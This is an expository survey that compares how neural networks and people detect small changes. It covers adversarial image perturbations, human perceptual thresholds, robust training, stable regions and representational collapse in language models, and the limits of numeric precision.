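Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input because they are too linear. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise each value with a positive weight by ε and lower each value with a negative weight by ε, so every change increases the sum. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the sum rises by εnm.

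A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Changing each by 8/255, a common limit in this research, shifts the unit by about 4,700m if every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only about ε√n m, or 12m. Matching the signs therefore makes the shift √n times larger, which is 388 times here. The table assumes all weights have the same absolute size; if they vary, the advantage is somewhat smaller.

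| Image | Values | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 25m | 0.9m | 28 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 96m | 1.7m | 55 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4,722m | 12m | 388 |

Whether a shift of 4,700m is large depends on how much the unit's activation varies between ordinary images. Suppose each input value typically varies by 0.25. If the values varied independently, the activation would typically vary by 97m, and the adversarial shift would be almost 50 times as large. If the images varied exactly along the unit's weights, the activation would vary by about 37,600m, and the adversarial shift would be an eighth of that. A network is therefore most vulnerable when its weights match patterns that are faint in real images.

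In a deep network, the gradient of the error with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient in their fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. A change of about one brightness step per value made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the method gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. Error rates stayed at 86% to 90% when a network was trained on images with random noise of that size, but training on adversarial images cut the rate to 17.9%. The linear account predicts this difference, because random noise almost never lines up with the gradient.

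Later researchers kept the method but revised the explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that regions are denser along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This rules out strict linearity between an image and its adversarial version, but the network could still be approximately linear there, because the output can keep changing in the same direction across many regions.

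*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes two further explanations. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks use features that predict the label without causing it, and that people may be far less sensitive to these features. Ford and colleagues argued that any classifier, human or machine, that makes some errors under random noise must have adversarial examples in high dimensions.

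The second argument is simplest for a flat decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If random noise with standard deviation σ in each value pushes an image across the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be about 2.3σ away, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the full noise vector is about 388σ long. The shortest adversarial perturbation is therefore about 170 times shorter than noise that leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time.

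### Whether a flipped label measures a threshold

*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021) proposed using these perturbations to define a difference threshold for machines. The method alters an image in small steps that follow the gradient, with penalties to keep it looking natural, and stops at the first step that changes the label. The machine's just-noticeable difference is the difference between the original image and the image at that step. For ImageNet photographs, the largest change to any value averaged 0.0002, a small enough fraction of a brightness step that saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away.

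In the earlier example of a network that outputs only whether a number exceeds 500, the flip threshold depended only on the distance to 500. A simple image classifier behaves similarly. Suppose the label depends on whether a score, s = w·x + b, is positive or negative. Changing every input value by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The label therefore flips at

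ε = |s|/‖w‖₁

If one instead assumes noise of size σ on the score and counts a d′ of 1 as reliable, the discrimination threshold is

ε = σ/‖w‖₁

The flip threshold and the discrimination threshold both shrink as the score responds more steeply to the input, but only the flip threshold depends on the image's own score. If ‖w‖₁ is 500, an image with a score of 2 flips at a change of 0.004 per value, about one brightness step, and an image with a score of 20 flips at about ten steps. With noise of 1, the discrimination threshold is 0.002 for both images. Adding 18 to b would multiply the first image's flip threshold by ten without affecting how well the score separates any two images.

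A flipped label shows that the network's output responds to a change of that size, which sets an upper limit on the smallest change that affects the output. An unchanged label is much weaker evidence that the network failed to detect a change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and these would count as undetected if detection were defined as a label flip.

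Akan and colleagues' curves also suggest that the definition marks a boundary. The network's label changed at step 63 for a picture of a dog and at step 70 for one of a parrot, and in both cases its confidence in the wrong label rose sharply just afterwards. The underlying scores could still have been changing steadily throughout, because a class's probability stays near zero until its score comes close to the highest score.

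The definition also involves a different task from the human just-noticeable difference. People in a threshold experiment judge whether anything has changed, while the classifier identifies the object. A fair comparison requires measuring both the smallest perturbation people can see and the smallest that changes their answer about the object.

### How small a perturbation people can see

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people increase a perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different from the original. Each participant did this for three photographs and ten directions of change, two of which came from adversarial attacks on a network. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed every attention check.

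For the panda photograph, the median threshold at which people notice a fast gradient sign perturbation works out at about 4 brightness steps per value, while the change that fooled GoogLeNet was about one step. For a photograph of a macaw, people noticed a stronger, repeated version of the attack at about 2 steps per value, but needed about 8.5 steps when the change pulled every value towards mid-grey. The threshold also depended on where the changes were. On a picture of a cat, the median threshold for changes to 288 red values was 37 steps around the eyes and 62 steps at scattered positions.

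Pixel p-norms are a family of distance measures that includes the largest change and ‖r‖₂. Sen and colleagues concluded that none of them matches what people see, though the 3-norm came closest. Two changes that both reach a limit such as 8/255 can therefore differ in how visible they are.

These thresholds may be lower than in everyday viewing, because participants could switch back and forth between versions of the same picture. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, removed that advantage by showing 330 people photographs of birds and asking whether each one was perturbed. People almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they detected changes of 4/255 more than half the time and changes of 8/255 over 80% of the time. Four-fifths of the photographs were perturbed, which could have encouraged people to answer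 "yes", but a general habit of answering "yes" would also have produced many "yes" answers at 1/255.

Another 2025 study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, found slightly higher thresholds using faces and a different kind of noise, meant to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. In a task with three options, where guessing gives 33% correct, people scored 35% at 4/255 and 60.8% at 8/255. Halfway between guessing and a perfect score is 67%, so the threshold by that standard is a little above 8/255.

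Ordinary networks fail well below these levels. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 73.7% of unaltered bird photographs but only 0.15% after perturbations of 1/255. This is strong evidence that networks react to changes people cannot see. The comparison is different at 8/255, where most people can see that something is wrong with the picture.

### Whether subtle changes sway people

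People might also respond to perturbations without being able to point them out. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, then had them choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers generated the perturbations using ten networks together, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image.

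People made more errors with the adversarial images than with the controls. To test whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular answer or just made the images harder to read, the researchers also showed pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered to make networks more likely to label it a dog. People chose the targeted label more often than chance. However, the changes were 32 to 40 brightness steps, large enough to see, so the experiment provides little evidence about invisible ones.

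Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and gave people unlimited time. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants. In the most carefully controlled one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered towards a class such as cat and the other towards a class such as truck. They had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks and the more truck-like version in others, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted image could not explain a consistent effect.

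At 2 steps, people chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. These rates correspond to sensitivities (d′) of about 0.07 and 1.5, a twentyfold difference. The human result was statistically reliable because the experiment pooled many answers, but 52% is far below the 75% correct that usually defines a threshold.

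The experiment also did not show that the influence was unconscious. The two versions stayed on the screen side by side, and participants may have seen some of the differences. In a separate control, people found the adversarial images more distorted than images with a mirrored perturbation, although this difference in perceived distortion did not explain their choices.

Evidence from more obviously artificial images is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answer options, agreement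 fell to near chance. Their criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, because both options there were versions of the same photograph.

### How far robust training has narrowed the gap

Training on adversarial images, usually called adversarial or robust training, makes networks less sensitive to these perturbations. The perturbations that still fool the trained network are also more effective on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed perturbations using ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50, then showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine labels. Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, while those of size ‖r‖₂ = 30 from a robust network changed about 90% of them.

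Disrupting people typically took a perturbation about twice as large as disrupting a separately trained robust network to the same degree. The gap is much larger with ordinary networks. But a ‖r‖₂ of 30 is not especially small, because spread evenly over 150,528 values between 0 and 1, it changes each by about 20 brightness steps. The experiment therefore shows that smaller changes can mislead people than researchers had assumed, but not that people respond to changes they cannot see. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that perturbations from robust networks can also help people classify animals.

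Robust networks still make more errors on images altered by the smallest perturbations than on unaltered images. Redgrave and Czajka's robust versions of ResNet-50 classified 35% to 57% of unaltered bird photographs correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary version. With perturbations of size 1/255, the robust versions classified 28% to 44% correctly, compared with 0.15% for the ordinary version. At 8/255, no robust version exceeded 6%.

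Perfect accuracy is not always the right target, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that people therefore reach only about 90% accuracy on the small images of CIFAR-10 when perturbations of up to 8/255 are allowed. Their best network reached 74%.

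A network that is robust to one type of change may not be robust to another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares people and networks on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. At the higher opacity, the best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly. Training on such patterns brought one architecture close to human performance.

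Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that each made two robust networks give different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks tested each agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of other people matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

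The average of 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches whichever label a person picks, but the design did not guarantee that none of the four networks would be consistently closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the remaining gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

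## The case that networks lose differences people see easily

Szegedy and colleagues fooled the image classifier AlexNet with changes averaging 1.7 brightness steps. Another version of AlexNet gave images the same labels after they were changed by about 85 steps. This tolerance is the simplest evidence for the third view, that networks lose differences people see easily. Other evidence comes from language models, where sizeable changes to the activations sometimes barely affect the output, and from computer arithmetic, whose limited precision can erase small differences.

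### Distortions that leave the label unchanged

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, trained a network to distort images as much as possible without changing the labels that classifiers gave them. The distorted images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 9.56 decibels (dB). This measure is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(L/E)

where L is the full range of brightness values and E is the root-mean-square change per value, so a lower figure means a stronger distortion. On a scale from 0 to 255, 9.56 dB corresponds to a change of about 85 steps. Jin and colleagues cite 25 to 35 dB as the usual limit in models of human vision, which is about 14 to 4.5 steps.

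The images came from CIFAR-10. Four classifiers (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) stayed fixed while the distorting network learned. Its training rewarded it for preserving the classifiers' original labels, making the distortion large, and placing the changes where they least affected the label. All four classifiers gave every distorted training image its original label, and they did so for 92% of new images on average. White noise of the same strength left only 15.5% of labels unchanged, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes, so the classifiers tolerate carefully designed changes but not large changes in general.

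A classifier can register a distortion without changing its label. Here, the distorting network also learned from the classifiers' responses, so it could have learned to add patterns that push them towards the original label, like an adversarial perturbation in reverse. Adding the distortion made for a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck would test this. If the classifiers' scores for "cat" then rose, the distortion would be supplying evidence for that label.

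As with Akan and colleagues' threshold, the comparison with people mixes two tasks, noticing a change and naming an object. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their threshold "utility-oriented". People can often name an object in a badly degraded picture too, and the study did not measure how much of this kind of distortion they could tolerate and still do so.

The harmless distortions that Zhao and colleagues trained inside networks extend this method. For image classification, they distorted the last set of activations before the final classifying step, and they chose by hand the weight of the training penalty for changes in the output. When they scaled the learned distortion up or down, most networks performed stably up to its learned size and worse beyond it. The learned size therefore marks the limit of what these networks tolerate in that direction, but a different penalty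 weight could have produced a different distortion with a different limit.

Zhao and colleagues express the size of a distortion as a fraction of the size of the activations. This makes networks with different scales comparable, but it does not test whether tolerance grows in proportion to the activations, as Weber's law would require. They found that tolerance varies across an image. When they rounded activations more coarsely where predicted tolerance was higher, networks performed better than when they assigned the same rounding steps at random.

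### Stable regions in the residual stream

A more direct way to look for lost differences is to change a network's activations gradually and measure how much the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

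The experiment starts with two prompts. Let A and B be their residual streams at the last token, after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with a mixture,

A + α(B − A)

so that α = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and α = 1 replaces it with B. They then measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its original value. They repeated this for 50 values of α and divided each distance by the distance at α = 1.

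One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". As α increased, the output of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2-0.5B changed little at first, then abruptly, then little again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that each prompt lies in a stable region, where small changes to the activations have little effect on the output.

The effect on thresholds can be large. Suppose the relative distance follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and the output has noise of 0.001. The threshold is the noise divided by the slope. At the midpoint the slope is 2.5, so the threshold is 0.0004. At either end the slope is about 0.066, so the threshold is 0.015. The network is therefore almost 40 times less sensitive near an actual prompt than at the boundary between two prompts.

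Janiak and colleagues next ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both model families, OLMo and Qwen2, the jump was steeper in larger models. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became steeper as the models trained on more text, though this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

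A steeper average jump could mean that a model is losing distinctions, but it could also come from new regions forming. Janiak and colleagues mapped the output over flat slices of the residual stream, and in some of these maps, regions appear to split during training. Each split would give the model a distinction it previously lacked.

Pairs of similar prompts are more relevant to whether models lose real differences, and they gave a different result. When one prompt ended in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output distance in Qwen2-0.5B grew almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. But linear growth also means that a tenth of the change in the activations produces about a tenth of the change in the output, so the model does not suppress small steps between these prompts. Each curve is divided by its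 own final value, so it doesn't show how large the total change was. In the larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike, possibly because those models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

The flat stretches are clearest for mixtures of unrelated prompts, and most of those mixtures are vectors no actual text would produce. So stable regions are good evidence that models are insensitive to some changes in their activations, but weak evidence that they fail to distinguish different texts.

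The main experiments used only small models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Google's Gemma. Two years later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reported a flat stretch in Gemma-2-9B. Slightly rotating the activations at an early layer, while keeping their length fixed, had little effect near the end of the model. The two results may not conflict, because the experiments changed the activations in different ways and may have used different versions of Gemma.

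Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They mainly measured the angle at which the response reached half its maximum along a given direction. Any rising curve has such a point, so these results are better evidence of how sensitivity differs between directions than of how flat the curves are.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim prefer to explain the flat stretch as error correction. Models probably represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and each leaves small traces on the others. A model that filtered out these traces would compute more reliably. The researchers also consider that training may produce a general robustness, or that later layers may pull unnatural activations back towards those that real text produces, which could also help a model recover after an experimenter injects a vector.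 On any of these accounts, a flat stretch could be useful because many of the small changes it removes would be noise.

### Representational collapse

Another argument does apply to real inputs. In every attention layer, a transformer computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. If the weights are fairly even, each of n tokens contributes about 1/n of the average, so a single token matters less as the text gets longer.

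The simplest case is a layer that averages ones and zeros with equal weights. A sequence of n ones averages 1, and changing a single one to a zero lowers the average to 1 − 1/n. The two averages always differ, but a computer stores them with limited precision. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), the default 16-bit format in many large-scale training systems is bfloat16 (bf16), which uses 8 bits for a number's exponent and 7 for its leading digits. Between 0.5 and 1, the numbers it can store are 1/256 apart.

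With 100 tokens, the second average is 0.99, which bf16 rounds to 0.9883. With 300 tokens, it is 0.9967, which rounds to 0.9961. From 512 tokens on, the average is at least as close to 1 as to 0.9961, the next bf16 value down, and it rounds to exactly 1. The two sequences then have the same stored average, so no later calculation that uses only that average can tell them apart. In formats with more digits, this happens only with longer sequences.

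| Format | Gap between numbers just below 1 | Length at which one zero disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bf16 | 1/256 | 512 tokens |
| fp16 | 1/2,048 | 4,096 tokens |
| fp32 | 1/16,777,216 | about 34 million tokens |

This assumes that the computer rounds only the final average. If it also kept a running total in bf16, a count of ones would stop at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) found that training repeatedly broke down when attention kept its running sums in bf16, but not in the runs that used fp32 for them.

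Attention can also avoid the problem by weighting tokens unevenly. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the zero scores 10 higher than every other token, it receives 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 18% among 100,000. Its weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n only once the number of tokens, n, is much larger than e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result for whole transformers in *Transformers need glasses!* and called it representational collapse. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more, such as a row of ones and the same row with an extra one. As the sequences get longer, their final vectors become arbitrarily close. The proof requires bounded activations and position signals that fade with distance.

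The theorem does not cover every pair of sequences that differ in one token. Each layer adds its average to the token's existing vector, so if two sequences end in different tokens, that difference can reach the output directly. Repeating the last token prevents this because both sequences then end in the same token. Barbero and colleagues also show that two alternating patterns of attention scores, one starting high and the other low, produce attention weights that do not converge as the sequence grows.

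They then measured the collapse in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in two sequences, one of which had an extra 1. At around 50 digits, the difference between the final representations was close to the limit of machine precision. Fifty is far fewer than 512, but the averaging example can explain it if the prompt contains, say, 15 other tokens. Going from 50 1s to 51 then raises their share from 0.769 to 0.773, a difference of 0.0035, while adjacent bf16 values in that range are 0.0039 apart. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart in a copying task.

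Barbero and colleagues also gave copying tasks to Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. A person would see the zero at once. The model did much better when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a one. The hint could have changed how the model attended to the digits, and the improvement suggests that the zero was still available somewhere in the model. If so, the errors were at least partly failures to use that information.

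### Evidence on collapse since 2024

A year later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors in a transformer, whether its weights are random or trained. Some weights do give different prompts the same vector, but the probability of reaching such weights through random initialization and ordinary training is zero.

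The two theorems are compatible. In the averaging example, the difference of 1/n never reaches zero, so exact arithmetic would always distinguish the sequences. The collapse matters only because of rounding, which Nikolaou and colleagues' proof excludes by assuming exact arithmetic.

Their experiments are more informative about ordinary text. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the final vectors of about 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as the same if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and no model produced the same vector for two prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between vectors grew with prompt length at first and then levelled off, whereas it should have shrunk if collapse affected all long prompts.

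The threshold for a match was very strict, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, so these distances are safe from rounding error only if the vectors are short enough. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) found that running a Gemma-4 model in bf16 instead of fp32 typically shifted its vectors by 0.3% to 1.3% of their length. A distance of 0.62 is bigger than a 1% shift only if the vectors are shorter than 62. The sampled prompts also differed in many places, whereas Barbero and colleagues' theorem is about long sequences that are almost identical.

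Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from a model's activations. Their algorithm starts at the first token and, at each position, tries tokens until one reproduces the stored vector. It recovered every token of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, and of 50 shorter prompts in each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. The algorithm uses the vectors at all positions, not just the last. A digit that has little effect on the final vector can therefore still be represented at its own position, where later tokens can attend to it. This fits the effect of the hint on Gemini.

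In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) argue that models lose differences in short texts too. They replaced one token in a sentence with a similar one, such as "their" with "there" or 1847 with 1851, and measured the distance between the resulting vectors in a billion-parameter model. The distances stayed near zero through most layers and grew only towards the end. For numerals, they remained small even in the last layers.

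For most of the tokens, Jaiswal and colleagues' own measurements count against their claim that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it. If two runs had identical vectors at every position in a middle layer, all later layers would be identical too. The distances grew again near the end, so the difference must have survived. The distances are also absolute, and transformers of this kind rescale each vector before every layer uses it, so a small distance between two short vectors can be a large relative difference.

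They argue mathematically for a weaker and more plausible claim, that small differences are hard to use. If two vectors are δ apart and a layer can stretch distances by at most a factor of K, its outputs can be at most Kδ apart. Suppose δ is 0.1, K is 5, and the task requires outputs 2 units apart. The outputs can differ by at most 0.5, so at least one must be wrong by 0.75 or more. A larger K would solve this but would also amplify every other small change, including noise.

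Limited precision still leaves room for a huge number of different inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved an upper limit on how many a transformer can distinguish. If each vector has d entries between −r and r, with a precision of ε, a prompt of m vectors allows at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different inputs. The vectors in Qwen2-0.5B have 896 entries, and its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. If every entry could take 256 distinguishable values, a single vector could in principle specify a sequence of about 416 tokens. The formula treats the storable numbers as evenly spaced and permits prompts that do not correspond to words, so ordinary prompts will fall well short of it. Even so, 16-bit arithmetic is not short of values. Collapse happens because averaging brings certain inputs too close together, and Meyer and colleagues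 describe the settings that Barbero and colleagues studied as "highly synthetic".

### Whether arithmetic alone produces Weber's law

Limited precision might also explain why networks discriminate magnitudes by ratio. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is 1/16 near 10, 1/2 near 100 and 4 near 1,000, so it grows with the numbers and is always between 0.4% and 0.8% of their size. If a network stores a magnitude as a single activation proportional to it, rounding gives the network a Weber fraction of 0.004 to 0.008, whatever its training data.

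The condition is restrictive. If the network instead stores S + 1,024, the gap is 8 for any S up to 1,024, so the threshold no longer depends on S. The zero among the ones is similar, because the network stores the zero's small contribution as a departure from 1.

A fixed offset can hide the differences between a network's outputs. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the scores for possible next tokens are near 1,000. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, but the 16-bit format bf16 can store numbers that large only in steps of 4 or 8. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that running the model in bf16 loses the ranking of the tokens and raises the prediction error from 4.55 to 6.68 nats. Keeping the weights in bf16 but doing the arithmetic in fp32 gave an error of 4.56 nats.

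Most activations probably resemble the offset case more than the proportional one, because a network usually spreads a quantity over many activations that also carry other information. The rounding error in each activation depends on its total size, not on the size of the part that represents S. Rounding errors also build up across layers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the distance between bf16 and fp16 versions of the same vectors in TinyLlama-1.1B grew steadily from 0.002 to 0.92 over 22 layers.

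Normalisation is another possible source of ratios. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the whole vector changes nothing. If a network represented S only by the vector's length, the next layer could not detect S at all. Suppose instead that S is one component of the vector and the rest has a fixed length b. After normalisation, only the ratio S/b remains. With fixed noise σ, the threshold is

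ΔS = σ(S² + b²)/b

Averaging by attention has a similar effect. Barbero and colleagues show that a transformer without position signals, in which every token can attend to every other, retains only the ratios between the counts of different tokens, so it cannot tell "10" from "1100". If S tokens of one kind appear among b others and attention weights all tokens equally, their share is S/(S + b), and noise of fixed size σ on this share gives a threshold of σ(S + b)²/b for detecting a change in S.

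The table compares these cases, with b = 100 and σ = 0.001. The first two rows give the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers.

| Source of the limit | Threshold at 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding S to bf16 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Rounding S + 1,024 to bf16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Normalisation, then fixed noise | 0.10 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Averaging, then fixed noise | 0.12 | 0.4 | 12.1 |

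Under Weber's law, the threshold would grow tenfold from each column to the next, and only the first row comes close. In the last two rows, the threshold is nearly constant when S is small and grows with the square of S when S is large. Between S = 50 and S = 200, both thresholds grow exactly fourfold, as S does, so a researcher who tested only that range could wrongly conclude that either one follows Weber's law.

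When normalisation and rounding occur together, the result also depends on how later layers use the vector. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from an earlier theoretical design, which represents position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1) scaled to length 1. The first entry is 0.6975 for position 6 and 0.7000 for position 7, and bf16 rounds both to 0.6992. The second entries, 0.116 and 0.100, remain distinct. The design finds a position by multiplying corresponding entries of two vectors and adding the results. After rounding, position 7 scores higher with position 6 than with itself, so the network retrieves the wrong symbol even though the two vectors still differ.

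Limited precision therefore imposes a Weber-like limit only on networks that store a magnitude proportionally and separately from everything else, and whether a network does so depends on training. The limit is also too small to explain the ratio effects measured in language models. Even the smaller of Cacioli's two Weber fractions, 0.20, is at least 25 times the relative gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers.

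## How sensitivity depends on the direction of the change

A network can react to changes too small for people to see but not to some large ones, because its sensitivity depends on which pixels change together as well as how much they change. An image with n pixel values can change in n independent directions, and the network can have a different threshold for each direction and for every combination of them.

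### The Fisher information matrix

For a single magnitude, Fisher information is one number. For an image x made up of many values, it is a matrix:

F(x) = E[(∇ log p(r|x)) (∇ log p(r|x))ᵀ]

Here r is the noisy response, ∇ collects the slopes with respect to every pixel value, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Suppose the response consists of the network's activations f(x) plus independent bell-curve noise of width σ on each one. Let J, the Jacobian, be the table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. The derivation for a single magnitude carries over, with J in place of the slope μ′:

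F(x) = JᵀJ/σ²

Researchers usually set σ to 1, so that F is simply JᵀJ. A small change ε to the image moves the activations by about Jε. The network's sensitivity to that change is

d(ε) = √(εᵀFε)

which is the distance the activations move, divided by the noise. As Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, show, this is the d′ between the original image and the altered one. The threshold in any direction is the size of change at which d reaches 1.

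Take an image with just two pixels, a and b, and a network with two activations, 10(a − b) and 0.1(a + b). With noise of 1 on each activation, three changes reach the threshold:

| Change to the image | Shift in first activation | Shift in second activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a up by 0.05, b down by 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| a up by 0.1, b unchanged | 1 | 0.01 |
| a and b both up by 5 | 0 | 1 |

The network is a hundred times more sensitive to opposite changes, which move the pixels in opposite directions, than to joint changes, which move them in the same direction. An experimenter who altered one pixel at a time would find a threshold of 0.1 for each and would never discover that the network is so insensitive to joint changes. If people needed a change of 0.5 per pixel to detect either kind, the network would be ten times as sensitive as people to opposite changes and a tenth as sensitive to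 joint changes.

The output of an ordinary image classifier is always insensitive to some directions of change. A classifier with 150,528 input values and 1,000 class scores has a Jacobian with only 1,000 rows, so at least 149,528 independent directions have no effect on the scores to a first approximation. If the other 1,000 directions each have a sensitivity of 10, a change in a random direction has a typical sensitivity of √(1,000 × 10²/150,528), or about 0.8. An experimenter could therefore measure a sensitivity of 10, about 0.8 or 0 on the same network, depending on whether they tested the worst direction, a random one or an insensitive one.

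### The most and least noticeable changes

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested whether people are insensitive to the same directions as a model, which counting directions does not reveal. They computed the change to which a model is most sensitive and the change to which it is least sensitive, then measured how well people could see each one.

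The two changes are eigenvectors of F, directions that F stretches or shrinks without turning. If F multiplies an eigenvector by λ (its eigenvalue), the model's threshold in that direction is proportional to 1/√λ. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues are 200 for opposite changes and 0.02 for joint ones. Their ratio is 10,000, so the threshold for joint changes is √10,000 = 100 times as high.

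For a 224 × 224 colour image, F would have about 22.7 billion entries, too many to handle directly. Berardino and colleagues used power iteration, which requires only the product of F with one image at a time. It starts from random noise, multiplies it by F, rescales the result and repeats. Each round enlarges the most sensitive component relative to the rest, by a factor of 10,000 in the two-pixel case. To find the least noticeable change, they first subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of F. In the two-pixel case, this turns the eigenvalues 200 and 0.02 into 0 and −199.98, so the same procedure converges to the joint change.

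They did this for six photographs. On each trial a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. The threshold, estimated from 120 trials per distortion, was the strength at which the person was right 75% of the time. Each model's score was the natural logarithm of the ratio between people's thresholds for the changes it predicted to be least and most noticeable, averaged over people and photographs. A hundredfold ratio scores 4.6, and a model that treats all directions alike should score about 0. The score would be highest if the model's two changes were the ones people find hardest and easiest to see. A high score therefore shows that the model's changes are close to those, but it doesn't show that the model predicts the size of the ratio correctly.

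Ten people judged image changes derived from six layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to name objects. The changes predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see the deeper the layer they came from. In general, the changes predicted to be least noticeable also became easier to see, which means that the deeper layers were insensitive to changes people could see. Early layers therefore predicted human sensitivity better than the three deepest layers did. The deepest layer has fewer activations than the image has pixels, so it must have zero sensitivity to changes in some directions, and people may still see those changes.

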